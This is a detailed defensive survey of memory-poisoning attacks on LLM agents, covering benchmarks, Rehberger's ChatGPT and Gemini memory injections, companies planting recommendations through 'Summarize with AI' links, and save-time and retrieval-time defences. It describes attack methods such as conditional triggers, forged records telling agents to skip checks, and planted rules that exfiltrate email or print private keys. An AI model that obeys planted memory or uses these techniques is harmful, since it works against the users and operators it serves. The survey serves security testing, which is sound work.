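Agents that learn from experience save records of finished jobs as examples to follow. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records among them. Each false record describes a common task and presents an unsafe shortcut as a validated best practice. One such shortcut is to skip a data check and mark it as passed. The attack needs no trigger, because the agent can retrieve the record during any similar task.

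In one experiment, researchers tested a data-analysis agent from MetaGPT, an open-source agent framework, running on GPT-4o. Its memory held 100 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, 23 of them (47.9%) poisoned. The agent searched by both keywords and embeddings and kept the top results from each, so a poisoned record had to rank high in only one of the two searches.

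According to the abstract, the agent "adopts the embedded unsafe patterns", but the experiment counted only what the agent fetched, not what it did next. The attack also depends on the agent running code from a planted document, and that code builds the whole test store, including the good records. An attacker whose code the agent will run has more direct ways to cause harm. The retrieval result is still useful because a few records worded like everyday requests made up nearly half of what the agent fetched.

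### Four write channels and nine weaknesses

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, stepped back from single attacks and mapped how an outsider's text can get into memory at all. Their attacker has content-only access. They describe four write channels, which differ in what starts the write and what decides the content:

1. **Explicit instruction:** the text tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves it as given.
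2. **Standing policy:** the operator's instructions tell the agent to save useful information, and the model judges that the text qualifies.
3. **Compaction:** the context window fills up or the session ends, and the model summarises the session into memory.
4. **Experience to procedure:** the agent finishes a job and saves the steps as a skill to reuse.

The forged supplier email would exploit the standing policy. The assistant is supposed to note changes of bank details, so the email can work without asking it to remember anything.

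Dash and colleagues trace these openings to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably tell instructions from data and loses track of where a statement came from. Two more are in the operator's instructions, which are vague about what to save and don't separate trusted from untrusted material during compaction.

The other five belong to the software:

- Nothing checks an entry before the software stores it.
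- All sources share one context window.
- An attacker can set off compaction by supplying a long text.
- Nothing checks a new skill.
- An agent that refines its own skills may build on a poisoned step, because it treats every run without an error as confirmation.

### What MPBench measured

To test the channels, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases in six classes. In each case, the agent meets a hostile text during a task. A judge model then inspects the agent's memory, and a new session presents a related request. The study reports two rates, and both need care:

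- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ends up in memory. Elsewhere this would be called write success.
- Retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of those successful writes after which the agent's behaviour in the later session reflects the instruction. Despite its name, it measures use. It is a different quantity from the retrieval rate that Zang and colleagues report under the same initials.

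Across the study's two agents, ASR averaged 50.46% and RSR averaged 41.05%. Both agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, are open source and ran on GPT-OSS-120B, but their results differed widely.

| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw ASR | OpenClaw RSR | HERMES ASR | HERMES RSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit command | An order to save something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
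| Conditional command | An order that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Salience-driven compaction | A claim repeated so often that a summary keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Policy-conformant fact | A false fact that looks worth saving | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | An invented record of a successful job | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
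| Skill procedure | A harmful step in a job that the agent saves as a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, so the headline averages describe neither agent well.

Both agents ran the same model, so the gap must come from the software and its instructions. HERMES saves more freely and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is present each time. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model runs a search. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and read memory more freely are easier to poison. Two agents are a small sample, but the mechanism makes sense,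 and it means that a setting someone chose to make an agent more helpful can matter more than the choice of attack.

The forged supplier email, the attack closest to the policy-conformant fact, succeeded from end to end in about one case in 200 on OpenClaw and more than one in four on HERMES. In Motwani's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed the reverse of the OpenClaw pattern, resisting planted instructions but not false details, so the low OpenClaw rate doesn't prove that false facts are a minor threat.

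MPBench probably understates what a determined attacker could do. In the email, Slack and web cases, the agent received the hostile text in a labelled block with an instruction to treat it as untrusted, whereas a real email would arrive through a tool. MPBench also used attack texts that were fixed in advance and not tuned against the two agents, whereas PipePoison tunes its texts on local copies.

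### Demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, and by May the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found ways to tamper with it, according to Learn Prompting's *Hacking ChatGPT's Memory System using Prompt Injection*. Rehberger's own account, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, describes three routes. In one, a conversation referred to a Google document containing his instructions, and ChatGPT saved each item as a memory and recalled them in a new chat. Another route, using an uploaded image, also worked.

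Web browsing was harder to exploit because ChatGPT read the hostile page but at first refused to save anything. Rehberger got past this in two ways, neither reliable. In one, he put the instruction to save a memory after a request for a picture. In the other, the instruction took effect only after a later message from the user. He could also plant dozens of false memories at once or delete all the existing ones. ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice, which an attentive user could click to see what had changed.

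OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed, arguing that the flaw affects the integrity of the user's stored memories and of every later conversation.

In September 2024 he combined a planted memory with a leak in ChatGPT's macOS app. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that the memory made ChatGPT send the attacker whatever the user typed and whatever it replied, including in future chats. OpenAI had fixed the app by the time The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) covered the attack, but Futurism reported that the fix only closed the route for sending data out. Blocking that route is consistent with the lethal trifecta, but it did not address the false memory.

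Rehberger published a similar demonstration on Google's Gemini in February 2025, again using an instruction that takes effect only after the user acts. MPBench's conditional command class has the same structure and had the highest end-to-end success rate of any class on HERMES.

A researcher carried out the Gemini demonstration on a real product to expose a flaw, although Dash and colleagues list it among "real-world incidents". Rehberger's work shows that people could poison these products in 2024 and early 2025, but not that anyone was doing so to unsuspecting users or that the same methods still work.

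### Companies that plant recommendations

The evidence that memory poisoning is used in practice comes from Microsoft (2026), which found ordinary businesses doing it. In February 2026, its security researchers described websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

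Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts were written only to make the assistant treat the site as an authority, while the most aggressive were written to save complete marketing copy in its memory. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a software package for adding such buttons to a website. The tools' makers promote them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

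The figures count attempts. They cover only links in email, so they leave out links that appeared solely as buttons on web pages. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a planted memory is hypothetical.

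Still, any assessment should include this method, because the planted text arrives in the box where users type. Software that records where each memory came from could easily label that text as the user's own request. Dash and colleagues' threat model excludes this route by assuming that the attacker can't send messages as the user. An agent could therefore do well on MPBench and still save an advertiser's instruction after one click.

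The harm may also come from people other than the company that planted the memory. Many of the sites have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust whatever strangers post there.

### Corruption without an attacker

An agent can also corrupt its own memory. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research model in training had written spurious instructions into its task summaries, and that one of them changed the model's answer in the next context window.

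## Testing an agent's memory across sessions

A memory attack may do nothing in the session where the agent first reads the hostile text. In one set of runs in *MemoryDojo*, agents carried out the attacker's goal in 19% of those first sessions, but in 71% of runs they did so in at least one later session. A test that covers only the first session would miss most of the harm.

### The procedure

1. Fill the memory with realistic genuine entries and save a copy of it, together with anything else that outlasts a session.
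2. Give the agent a normal task in which it comes across the planted content the way it would in real use.
3. End the session.
4. Compare the memory with the saved copy and read what changed.
5. Run later tasks in fresh sessions, some related to the planted content and some not.
6. Restore the saved copy and run the same tasks without the planted content.
7. Restore it again and repeat the whole sequence.

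For the accounts-payable assistant, the planted content could be one notice forged in a supplier's name among a day's real supplier emails, and the normal task would be to process the mailbox. The later tasks might be to pay that supplier's next invoice, pay a different supplier and total the month's spending.

Planted content may remain available to the agent after the first session. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested agents over four sessions. In the first, the agent read a false compliance memo telling it to copy outgoing email to an outside "audit" address. Two sessions of unrelated work followed, and in the last session the agent was asked for a project email. The memo stayed in the document collection throughout, and in 1,480 of 2,520 attack runs the agent searched that collection again during the unrelated work. For the models that did this, Leong can't say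 how much of the later harm came from memory. Deleting the memo before the later sessions would test memory alone. Leaving it in place is closer to real use, so both versions of the test are worth running.

In step 4, counting calls to the save function isn't enough. GPT-5.6 Luna called it in all ten of Leong's runs but never stored the attacker's address. Claude Opus 4.8 stored the address in four of ten runs, each time inside a security warning. What the agent stores seems to affect its later behavior a lot. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, agents whose memory held a plain instruction to forward email obeyed it in 11 of 17 runs. Agents that had stored a warning, a note to verify the address first, or nothing about it did so in none of 23 runs.

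The later tasks have to give the agent a reason to take the dangerous action. Leong's last session originally asked only for a draft email and supplied no project news for it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each, which looked like resistance. Leong then supplied some news and asked the agents to send the email. GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, Sol in 5 of 20 and Haiku in 6 of 20. For the same reason, a test of the payments assistant that only asked questions about a supplier could miss the wrong payment.

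Testers should score what the agent does, because its remarks are a poor guide to its behavior. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, gave coding agents 36 tasks with and without a memory file that told them to leave out security checks. Even agents that flagged the file as an attack still wrote vulnerable code. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, an open-source alternative, mentioned it almost exclusively in its reasoning, which a developer may never open.

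The run without planted content matters most for harms that also occur without an attack, such as wrongful refusals. It should include the same sessions as the attack run. Leong's control had only one session, so it could show that the scoring raised no false alarms, but not what the agent would have done after several sessions of ordinary work.

### From stage rates to the overall risk

Suppose the assistant saves 60% of forged notices, fetches half of the saved ones in a relevant later session, and changes its action because of 40% of those it fetches. For one later session, the chance of an effect is

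0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12%

Ten relevant sessions need a different calculation, because the assistant either saves the notice once or doesn't save it at all. Once the notice is in memory, each session has a 0.50 × 0.40 = 20% chance of an effect and an 80% chance of none. If the sessions are independent of each other from then on, the chance of at least one effect is

0.60 × (1 − 0.80¹⁰) ≈ 0.60 × 0.893 ≈ 0.54, or 54%

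The total can't exceed 60%, because 40% of the notices never got into memory. Applying the 12% ten times over would give 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%, which is too high.

The 54% assumes that sessions are independent, and that assumption is weak. In *MemoryDojo*, agents using the Letta memory system pursued the attacker's goal in 15.3% of later sessions when the attack text was in its basic form. Every run had at least two later sessions, so if sessions had been independent, at least 28% of runs would have had a later session in which the agent pursued that goal, but only 16.7% did. The harm was concentrated in a few runs, and in those runs the agent probably pursued the attacker's goal in most later sessions.

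What happens in one session can also affect how an agent behaves in the next. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, planted a rule in a coding agent's files telling it to add code that prints the user's private key. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in 60% of first coding tasks and 100% of second ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the agent becoming less suspicious once it could see the key-printing code in its own earlier file. The same model obeyed a rule to install an outdated software package in 80% of first tasks but only 10% of second ones, because the package was already installed and not because the model had become more careful.

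With the averages in the example, the share of runs with at least one effect over ten sessions could be anywhere from 12%, if the same runs go wrong every time, to 60%, if every saved notice eventually has an effect. The best way to narrow that range is to repeat the full ten-session sequence many times and count the runs with at least one effect.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an assessor runs the whole sequence 300 times and sees no wrong payment. The true rate needn't be zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

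(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

By the "rule of three", no failures in 300 trials still allows a true failure rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who can send 300 forged notices would expect three to work. The rule slightly overstates the possible failure rate for small tests, where the exact formula gives 26% for ten clean runs and 7% for forty.

The trials must be independent here too. Sending the assistant the same forged email 300 times mostly tests whether it responds consistently. Leong ran 5,040 trials on nine models with the models' randomness set to zero, and in almost every group of 40, every run had the same outcome. Leong puts the effective number of independent observations closer to the number of models than to 5,040. An assessor learns more by varying the wording, the supplier, the surrounding emails and the later requests.

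A test can also come back clean when very few attempts reached memory. If the assistant saved only 20 of the 300 notices, a clean result still puts an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate of the whole attack. But only those 20 cases show what happens after a notice is saved, and with so few, the success rate from that point on could be as high as 14%. This matters if someone later loosens the rules on what the assistant saves, because more notices could then reach memory. The assessor can measure the later stages properly by adding a direct-write test.

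Leong calculates that a test comparing two versions of an agent needs about 80 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0% and 10%, and about 250 per version to have the same chance of detecting one between 10% and 20%.

### False memories from a document

In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues tested "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a document leads an assistant to save a false memory about its user. The attacker controls only part of the document. One language model proposed a reusable wrapper that could carry any false memory, another criticised the failures, and the first tried again. Pulipaka and colleagues then tested the wrapper on 700 pairings of a document with an attacker's goal. In 500 pairs, the goal was to slant conversation, for example by inventing a preference for a brand. In the other 200, it was to make the agent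 act, for example by uploading the user's files to the attacker's server.

For the later sessions, they placed the false memories in the store themselves so that each model had the same number. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. The table gives the results for the goals that required action.

| Model | Saved, when the model runs its own memory | Saved, with a separate memory manager | Fetched for a related request | Used after fetching, related request | Used after fetching, unrelated request |
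| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 11% |

The agents fetched the false memory for only 13% to 18% of unrelated requests, so a test made up of random later tasks would find far less harm than one that includes a related request. End to end, the attack worked in 3% to 66% of related action tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. The figure of 60% to 89%, which readers may see quoted on its own, is how often agents used the memory once they had fetched it, although the paper's introduction calls it a retrieval rate.

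Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored low almost entirely because it rarely saved these memories in the first stage. Once they were in its context, it acted on 60% of them, so a user who imported memories from another assistant would lose the protection of that first stage. Sonnet also saved conversational goals much more often, at 64.2%.

Multiplying GPT-5.4's rates for related requests gives 79%, but the best end-to-end result for any model was 66%. This is probably because the memories a model saves aren't a random sample of the ones the researchers placed in the store.

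The separate memory manager writes memories from only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the document, so the false memory has to appear in the reply first. Pulipaka and colleagues passed the same conversations to five different managers. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the false memory 24.3% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stored it 63.8% of the time. An assessment that names only the main model therefore omits the choice of memory manager, which can more than double the rate at which false memories are stored.

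The choice of attack made an even larger difference. An older attack, which hides the false memory in an invented user review, got GPT-5.4 to save 3% of the action goals, against 97% for the new wrapper. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. This shows that the problem exists in real products, but it doesn't measure how often an attack works, because the researchers picked attacks that had already succeeded.

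### The same attack on five memory systems

*MemoryDojo*, published in November 2026, compares memory systems more than models. Its 155 task sequences cover office work, travel, banking and Slack, and each runs for 3 to 60 sessions. The attacker's text appears once, at the end of one tool result, usually in the first session, and everything after that is ordinary work. In the main tests, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and another model had tuned the attack text for each memory system on practice runs.

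The table's first four columns of figures come from sequences that each cover one kind of work and start with an empty memory. The last column comes from sequences that mix all four kinds of work and start after about 50 ordinary conversations.

| Memory system | Saved | Fetched, share of later sessions | Attacker's goal met, share of later sessions | Goal met in at least one later session, share of runs | The same share of runs, with earlier conversations in memory |
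| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

The figures for later sessions already include runs in which the agent saved nothing, so multiplying them by the first column would count those failures twice.

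Graphiti saved the attacker's text every time but retrieved it in under a third of later sessions. It keeps full records of what happened, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers examined, the store held the attacker's text word for word, but the search results left it out. A change to the search could remove this protection even if the stored text stayed the same.

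Letta's results show why tests should start with a realistic memory. Letta had the highest rate of harm per later session when its memory started empty, and no harm when it started with 50 stored conversations. The two tests also used different types of tasks, but that explains only part of the change. On mixed tasks without the stored conversations, Letta fetched the attacker's text in 55.7% of later sessions and met the attacker's goal in about 15%. With the conversations, it fetched the text in 7.9%. Someone choosing a memory system from the empty-memory results might have rejected Letta, even though it did best with the conversations stored.

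### Hostile text already in the files

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read plain-text instruction files in the user's project. For their July 2026 study, Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for an invented software engineer and wrote hostile rules directly into those files. One rule required the agent to write code that prints the user's private key, another to install a package version with known security flaws, and a third to recommend a particular credit card. They then gave the agent an ordinary request ten times for each combination.

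| Agent and model | Prints the private key | Installs the unsafe package | Recommends the card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger models refused the plainly malicious rule and mostly obeyed the one that looked like routine project set-up. But the three goals used different files, so the columns don't show which goal is easiest. Ten trials is also very few, and under the same conditions Haiku printed the key in 80% of these runs but 60% of the first tasks in the two-task test.

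Gadgil and colleagues also report that they found it difficult to make an agent overwrite its own files by putting hostile text in something it read. The workspace's instructions if anything favoured the attacker, because they told the agent to save anything useful without asking. But this finding comes from early attempts, and the paper gives no count or rate for them. Pulipaka and colleagues' jump from 3% to 97% is a good reason not to conclude much from the failure of a few untuned attacks. Attackers also have easier routes into these files, because developers copy instruction files from public repositories and adopt every rule in them.

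The study also checked what remained in the files at the end of the two-task test. This check found problems in two models that an assessor who recorded only harmful actions would have passed. Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but the rule was still in the file every time. When Opus spotted the credit-card rule, it typically warned the user and offered to delete it. This leaves the rule in place for the next session, which may run on a weaker model. GPT-5.2 never installed the unsafe package, but it once moved the instruction into the main instruction file, which the agent loads in every session.

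### Why the rates disagree

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.5, and it appears to behave differently in each. Pulipaka and colleagues found that it used 79% of fetched memories in related action tasks. In Leong's tests, it stored the attacker's address in 37 of 40 runs and sent email there in 8. Gadgil and colleagues report figures of 0%, 80% and 100% for it.

The results disagree mostly because the tests measured different things. Leong's 8 out of 40 covers the whole attack, from the first reading of the memo to the sent email, and the last request was only for a draft. Pulipaka and colleagues' 79% covers only what happens after the agent has fetched the memory. Gadgil and colleagues started with the rule in a file that the agent already had reason to trust, and their results depended heavily on whether the rule looked harmful. The tests also used different software, which can matter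 more than the model, as it did in MPBench.

The most useful published figure for the accounts-payable assistant would come from a test that combined an outside email, a memory full of genuine supplier notes and a later request to pay, but none of these studies has all three. Pulipaka and colleagues' related action tasks probably come closest. But Motwani found Sonnet 5.5 much better at resisting planted instructions than at resisting false details, so Sonnet 4.6 may well save a false account number more often than 6.5% of the time.

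### How an empty collection gave a false all-clear

Before the tests described above, Leong ran a quick check on 21 models, ten times each. The instructions told each agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them. Across 210 runs, no agent sent anything to the attacker. By the rule of three, the true rate should have been below 1.43%.

The 1.43% figure was calculated correctly, but the agents never encountered the attack because the document collection was empty. They searched it for compliance rules and found nothing. When Leong loaded the false memo and repeated the test on a larger set of 29 models, 18 of them sent email to the attacker at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had looked resistant, did so in all ten runs.

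Leong drew the Retrieval-Fidelity Criterion from this. Under it, a test counts as evidence about memory poisoning only if the agent can find the planted document through the channel it would really use. For the accounts-payable assistant, the forged notice has to be in the shared mailbox, in a form that the assistant's own mail search returns. Before trusting a clean result, the assessor should check the logs to confirm that the assistant read the notice.

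A second fault, a bug in the test software, had hidden some of the danger. It mixed up the inputs to the save function, which then stored a short label and discarded the attacker's instruction. With the memo loaded but the bug still present, GPT-5.1 sent email to the attacker in 12% of runs. After the fix, it did so in ten out of ten runs, and when Leong put the bug back the same day, it did so in none of ten. The agent called the save function normally throughout, so only someone who read the stored text would have noticed the bug.

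### When a defence deserves the credit

Leong tested a defence that filters unfamiliar email addresses out of memories as the agent recalls them. On one version of the model GLM-4.7-Flash, the attack succeeded in all 40 runs without the filter and in none of the 40 runs with it.

But the filter could act only when the agent recalled a memory, in the last session, and the two groups already differed in the first. In that first session, the agent called the save function four times without the filter and once with it, so something other than the filtering had changed its behaviour. Switching the filter on also added an extra tool to the agent's list, which the agent never used. The tool's presence in the list may have caused the difference, but Leong didn't test this.

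Under Leong's Defence Attribution Validity Criterion, a defence gets credit only if the protected and unprotected runs match in every session before the defence acts. The attack must also keep working on the unprotected agent after a system restart. Qwen 3.5 122B failed this second condition because the attack succeeded in 60 of 60 runs after one start of the software but in none of five after another, with the same model files and prompts. For the three models that met both conditions, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%.

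The same check is easy to run on the accounts-payable assistant. If a new rule is supposed to stop wrong payments when the assistant drafts them, the assistant should still save forged notices about as often as before. If it saves far fewer, the fall in wrong payments may have nothing to do with the rule, and the rule may not stop the payment if an attacker gets a forged notice into memory some other way.

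## Protecting memory and cleaning it after an attack

A control on an agent's memory can apply when the agent saves an entry, retrieves it, or acts on it. In two tests from July 2026 that combined controls on saving and retrieval, roughly one attack in ten still worked, and neither test let the attacker adapt to the defence. A company therefore also needs a control on the agent's actions and a way to repair the memory once it has been poisoned.

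### Deciding what may be saved

The most obvious control is to check each new memory entry before the software stores it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on 1,227 cases and ten models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. A direct attack puts a harmful claim in one entry. A split attack spreads the claim over several entries that each look plausible alone. A dormant attack uses an entry that matters only in a particular later situation. The table shows how often the agent's later response matched the attacker's goal.

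| Defence | All attacks | Direct | Split | Dormant | Correct answers with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before saving | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge before saving | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
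| Ranking by source reliability when fetching | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check, filter and ranking together | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check cut the success of direct attacks by 89%, but of split attacks by only 56% and of dormant ones by 64%. Gao and colleagues say the weakness is structural, because a check that reads one entry at a time can't detect harm that appears only when several entries combine or when a later situation triggers it. This explains split attacks better than dormant ones. In their example of a dormant attack, the entry tells the agent to send a copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address, and a checker can read that whole instruction before saving it. The language-model judge cut dormant attacks by 75%, about as much as direct ones (73%).

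Split attacks can also fail after getting past the checks, because the memory search doesn't always return all the pieces together. With write-time defences on, 38.59% of split attacks got into memory. When the search returned all the pieces together, 83.6% worked.

The reassuring results in the last column of the table come from clean runs that leave out the attacker's entry without putting an honest change in its place. These runs therefore don't measure how often a check would reject a real supplier's new bank details.

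The same question hangs over a stricter save policy from Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They attacked five memory agents with false claims and polite requests in emails and calendar invitations. Undefended agents saved about 98% of them, and the planted text changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time. Under the strictest policy, a language model scores each candidate entry from 0 to 1 on seven items, where 1 is safest. The software rejects the entry outright if the score for potential harm is below 0.6. Otherwise it calculates

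F = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × N

C is the average score for sensitivity and source trust. N is the average of the other four items: whether the entry contradicts other memories, gives instructions, can be verified and has a clear future use. The software rejects the entry if F is below 0.4. A second model then looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first model.

Suppose a forged notice of new bank details scores 0 for sensitivity (because it overrides sensitive data), 0.3 for its source (as a client's email would), and 1 on the other four items. F is then 0.49, which passes. Only the second model or the outright rejection can then stop the notice, and the outright rejection would probably stop an honest supplier's notice too, because both make the same claim.

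This policy let in an average of 15% of the attacks on three of the four models, but 77% on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. When Torres and colleagues added a check at retrieval, overall attack success fell below 12% on the three larger models and to 20% on Llama. Measured performance dropped only slightly. On A-MEM, the agent they describe in most detail, the score for how closely answers matched a reference mostly fell by 0.01 to 0.04, and the agent still usually chose the right tool. But the test covers only one invented working week, and its averages combine details that changed with details that didn't, so a policy that blocks legitimate changes could still score well.

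A policy that filters entries only by how useful they are likely to be gives very little protection, because a false entry, such as a wrong account number, can look extremely useful. Torres and colleagues' simplest version worked this way, and with GPT-5.4 mini it let in about 97% of the attacks.

### When a trust score goes wrong

Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1, and the software stored only entries that scored high enough. The score combined a model's assessment with checks for dangerous code and known attack phrases. It also used the correct answers from the test dataset, which a company wouldn't have.

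The test used 101 patient-swapping requests like those in MINJA. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, 23 candidate entries reached the scoring stage, and the software rejected all of them, which kept poisoned entries out but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the software accepted 82 of 151 entries, each with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned.

No change to the threshold would have fixed the second result, because the poisoned entries had the same score as the legitimate ones. The defence checked entries again when the agent fetched a memory, but it reused the first score, so it would have let all 54 through. The defence also lowers an entry's score as it ages, but this would have helped little, because a forged account number added yesterday would still have nearly its full score when a supplier's long-standing number had lost some of its own.

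### Recording where an entry came from

A provenance record lets the software judge an entry by its source instead of its wording. The simplest form is a cryptographic signature, which proves which component wrote the entry and that nobody has altered it since. Ouyang and Hou compared signatures alone with signatures plus a graph that records which entries the agent derived from which. Signatures alone stopped an attack that adds entries directly to the store, but failed against false records of past success and against poison that the agent had summarised into an entry of its own. Signatures plus the graph stopped all three attacks in a small test designed to isolate the mechanism.

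The graph has a drawback that gets worse over time. An assistant that reads a supplier mailbox every day will soon have few notes free of outside influence. If the software blocks every note that an outside email has influenced, the memory becomes nearly useless for payments. Ouyang and Hou instead estimate how much each source contributed to an entry. This keeps more of the memory usable, but a wrong estimate can let poison through.

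The label must also come from the software that received the text. If whoever writes an entry can fill in its source, an attacker with write access can enter "agent" and "verified". Even an accurate label doesn't show that a claim is true. If a thief takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends a new account number, the label will correctly show that the number came from the supplier's address.

### Keeping instructions out of the facts

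A company can store facts in fixed fields, such as supplier, account number, source and expiry date, and refuse to save free text. The agent then has no field in which to save an instruction to skip the phone call. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a supplier's document gives payment details that are valid only until 30 June, but the agent saves them without the date and pays an obsolete account in July. A compulsory expiry field would prevent this mistake.

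Fixed fields don't keep out false facts, because a forged account number fits the field as well as a real one. They also stop the agent from learning new procedures, which is much of the reason for giving some agents a memory.

Filters that look for instructions have the same gap. Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini to look for prompt injections in their attack texts. It caught 85% of those written as commands and 6% of those written as false facts or polite requests. A model trained specifically to detect injections caught neither kind. Dash and colleagues also found that defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. An assessor shouldn't accept a good score on an injection test as evidence that an agent's memory is safe.

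### Separating memories

Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA, which relies on a shared one. But users then no longer benefit from each other's work, which is why the hospital agent in Sunil and colleagues' tests shared its memory among all staff. Separate memories also don't stop an attack by hostile email, because the victim's own agent reads the email and saves the note in the victim's memory.

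Dividing memory by type of work can limit the damage further. In the mixed tasks of *MemoryDojo*, text planted to affect one type of work also changed the agent's behaviour in another, though less often, in four of the five memory systems. The company could keep the accounts-payable assistant's mailbox notes out of policy lookups, which don't require them. But the assistant needs those notes to draft payments, so the separation doesn't protect that task.

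### Checking entries when the agent fetches them

A check at retrieval can compare several entries at once and take the current task into account. In Gao and colleagues' test, ranking entries by source reliability at retrieval cut split attacks from 51.7% to 17.0%, probably because it kept some of the pieces out of the results. It barely affected direct and dormant attacks, which need only one entry to get through.

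Torres and colleagues' retrieval check uses a language model to drop entries that are irrelevant to the request, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. The test for contradictions works only if the memory already holds trusted information on the subject, so it can catch a forged account number for an established supplier but not for a new one. The check also adds a model call whenever the agent uses its memory, and wrongly dropping an entry can leave the agent without a fact it needs.

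### Forged records of the agent's own work

Some agents record which checks they have done so that they don't repeat them. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on these records called FARMA. An attacker who can write to the memory adds a few entries stating that a safety check is complete. Further entries cite the earlier ones as precedent, until the memory appears to hold a long history of successful work without the check. The agent then skips the check because its memory lists it as already done, even though no entry contains an instruction to skip anything.

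In 50 trials per condition, FARMA succeeded every time against a health-records agent on three models. It succeeded in 52% of trials against a question-answering agent and 48% against a shopping agent, both of which had competing evidence when they decided. A defence that looks for unusual entries did not help the health-records agent because the forged entries had become the norm.

Karamchandani and colleagues proposed SENTINEL as a defence. It has five layers, but only the last one mattered against FARMA. That layer, the Reasoning Guard, scores an entry on five signs of forgery:

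- a source that doesn't fit the content;
- a claim to more past runs than the memory holds;
- many stock phrases from decision logs;
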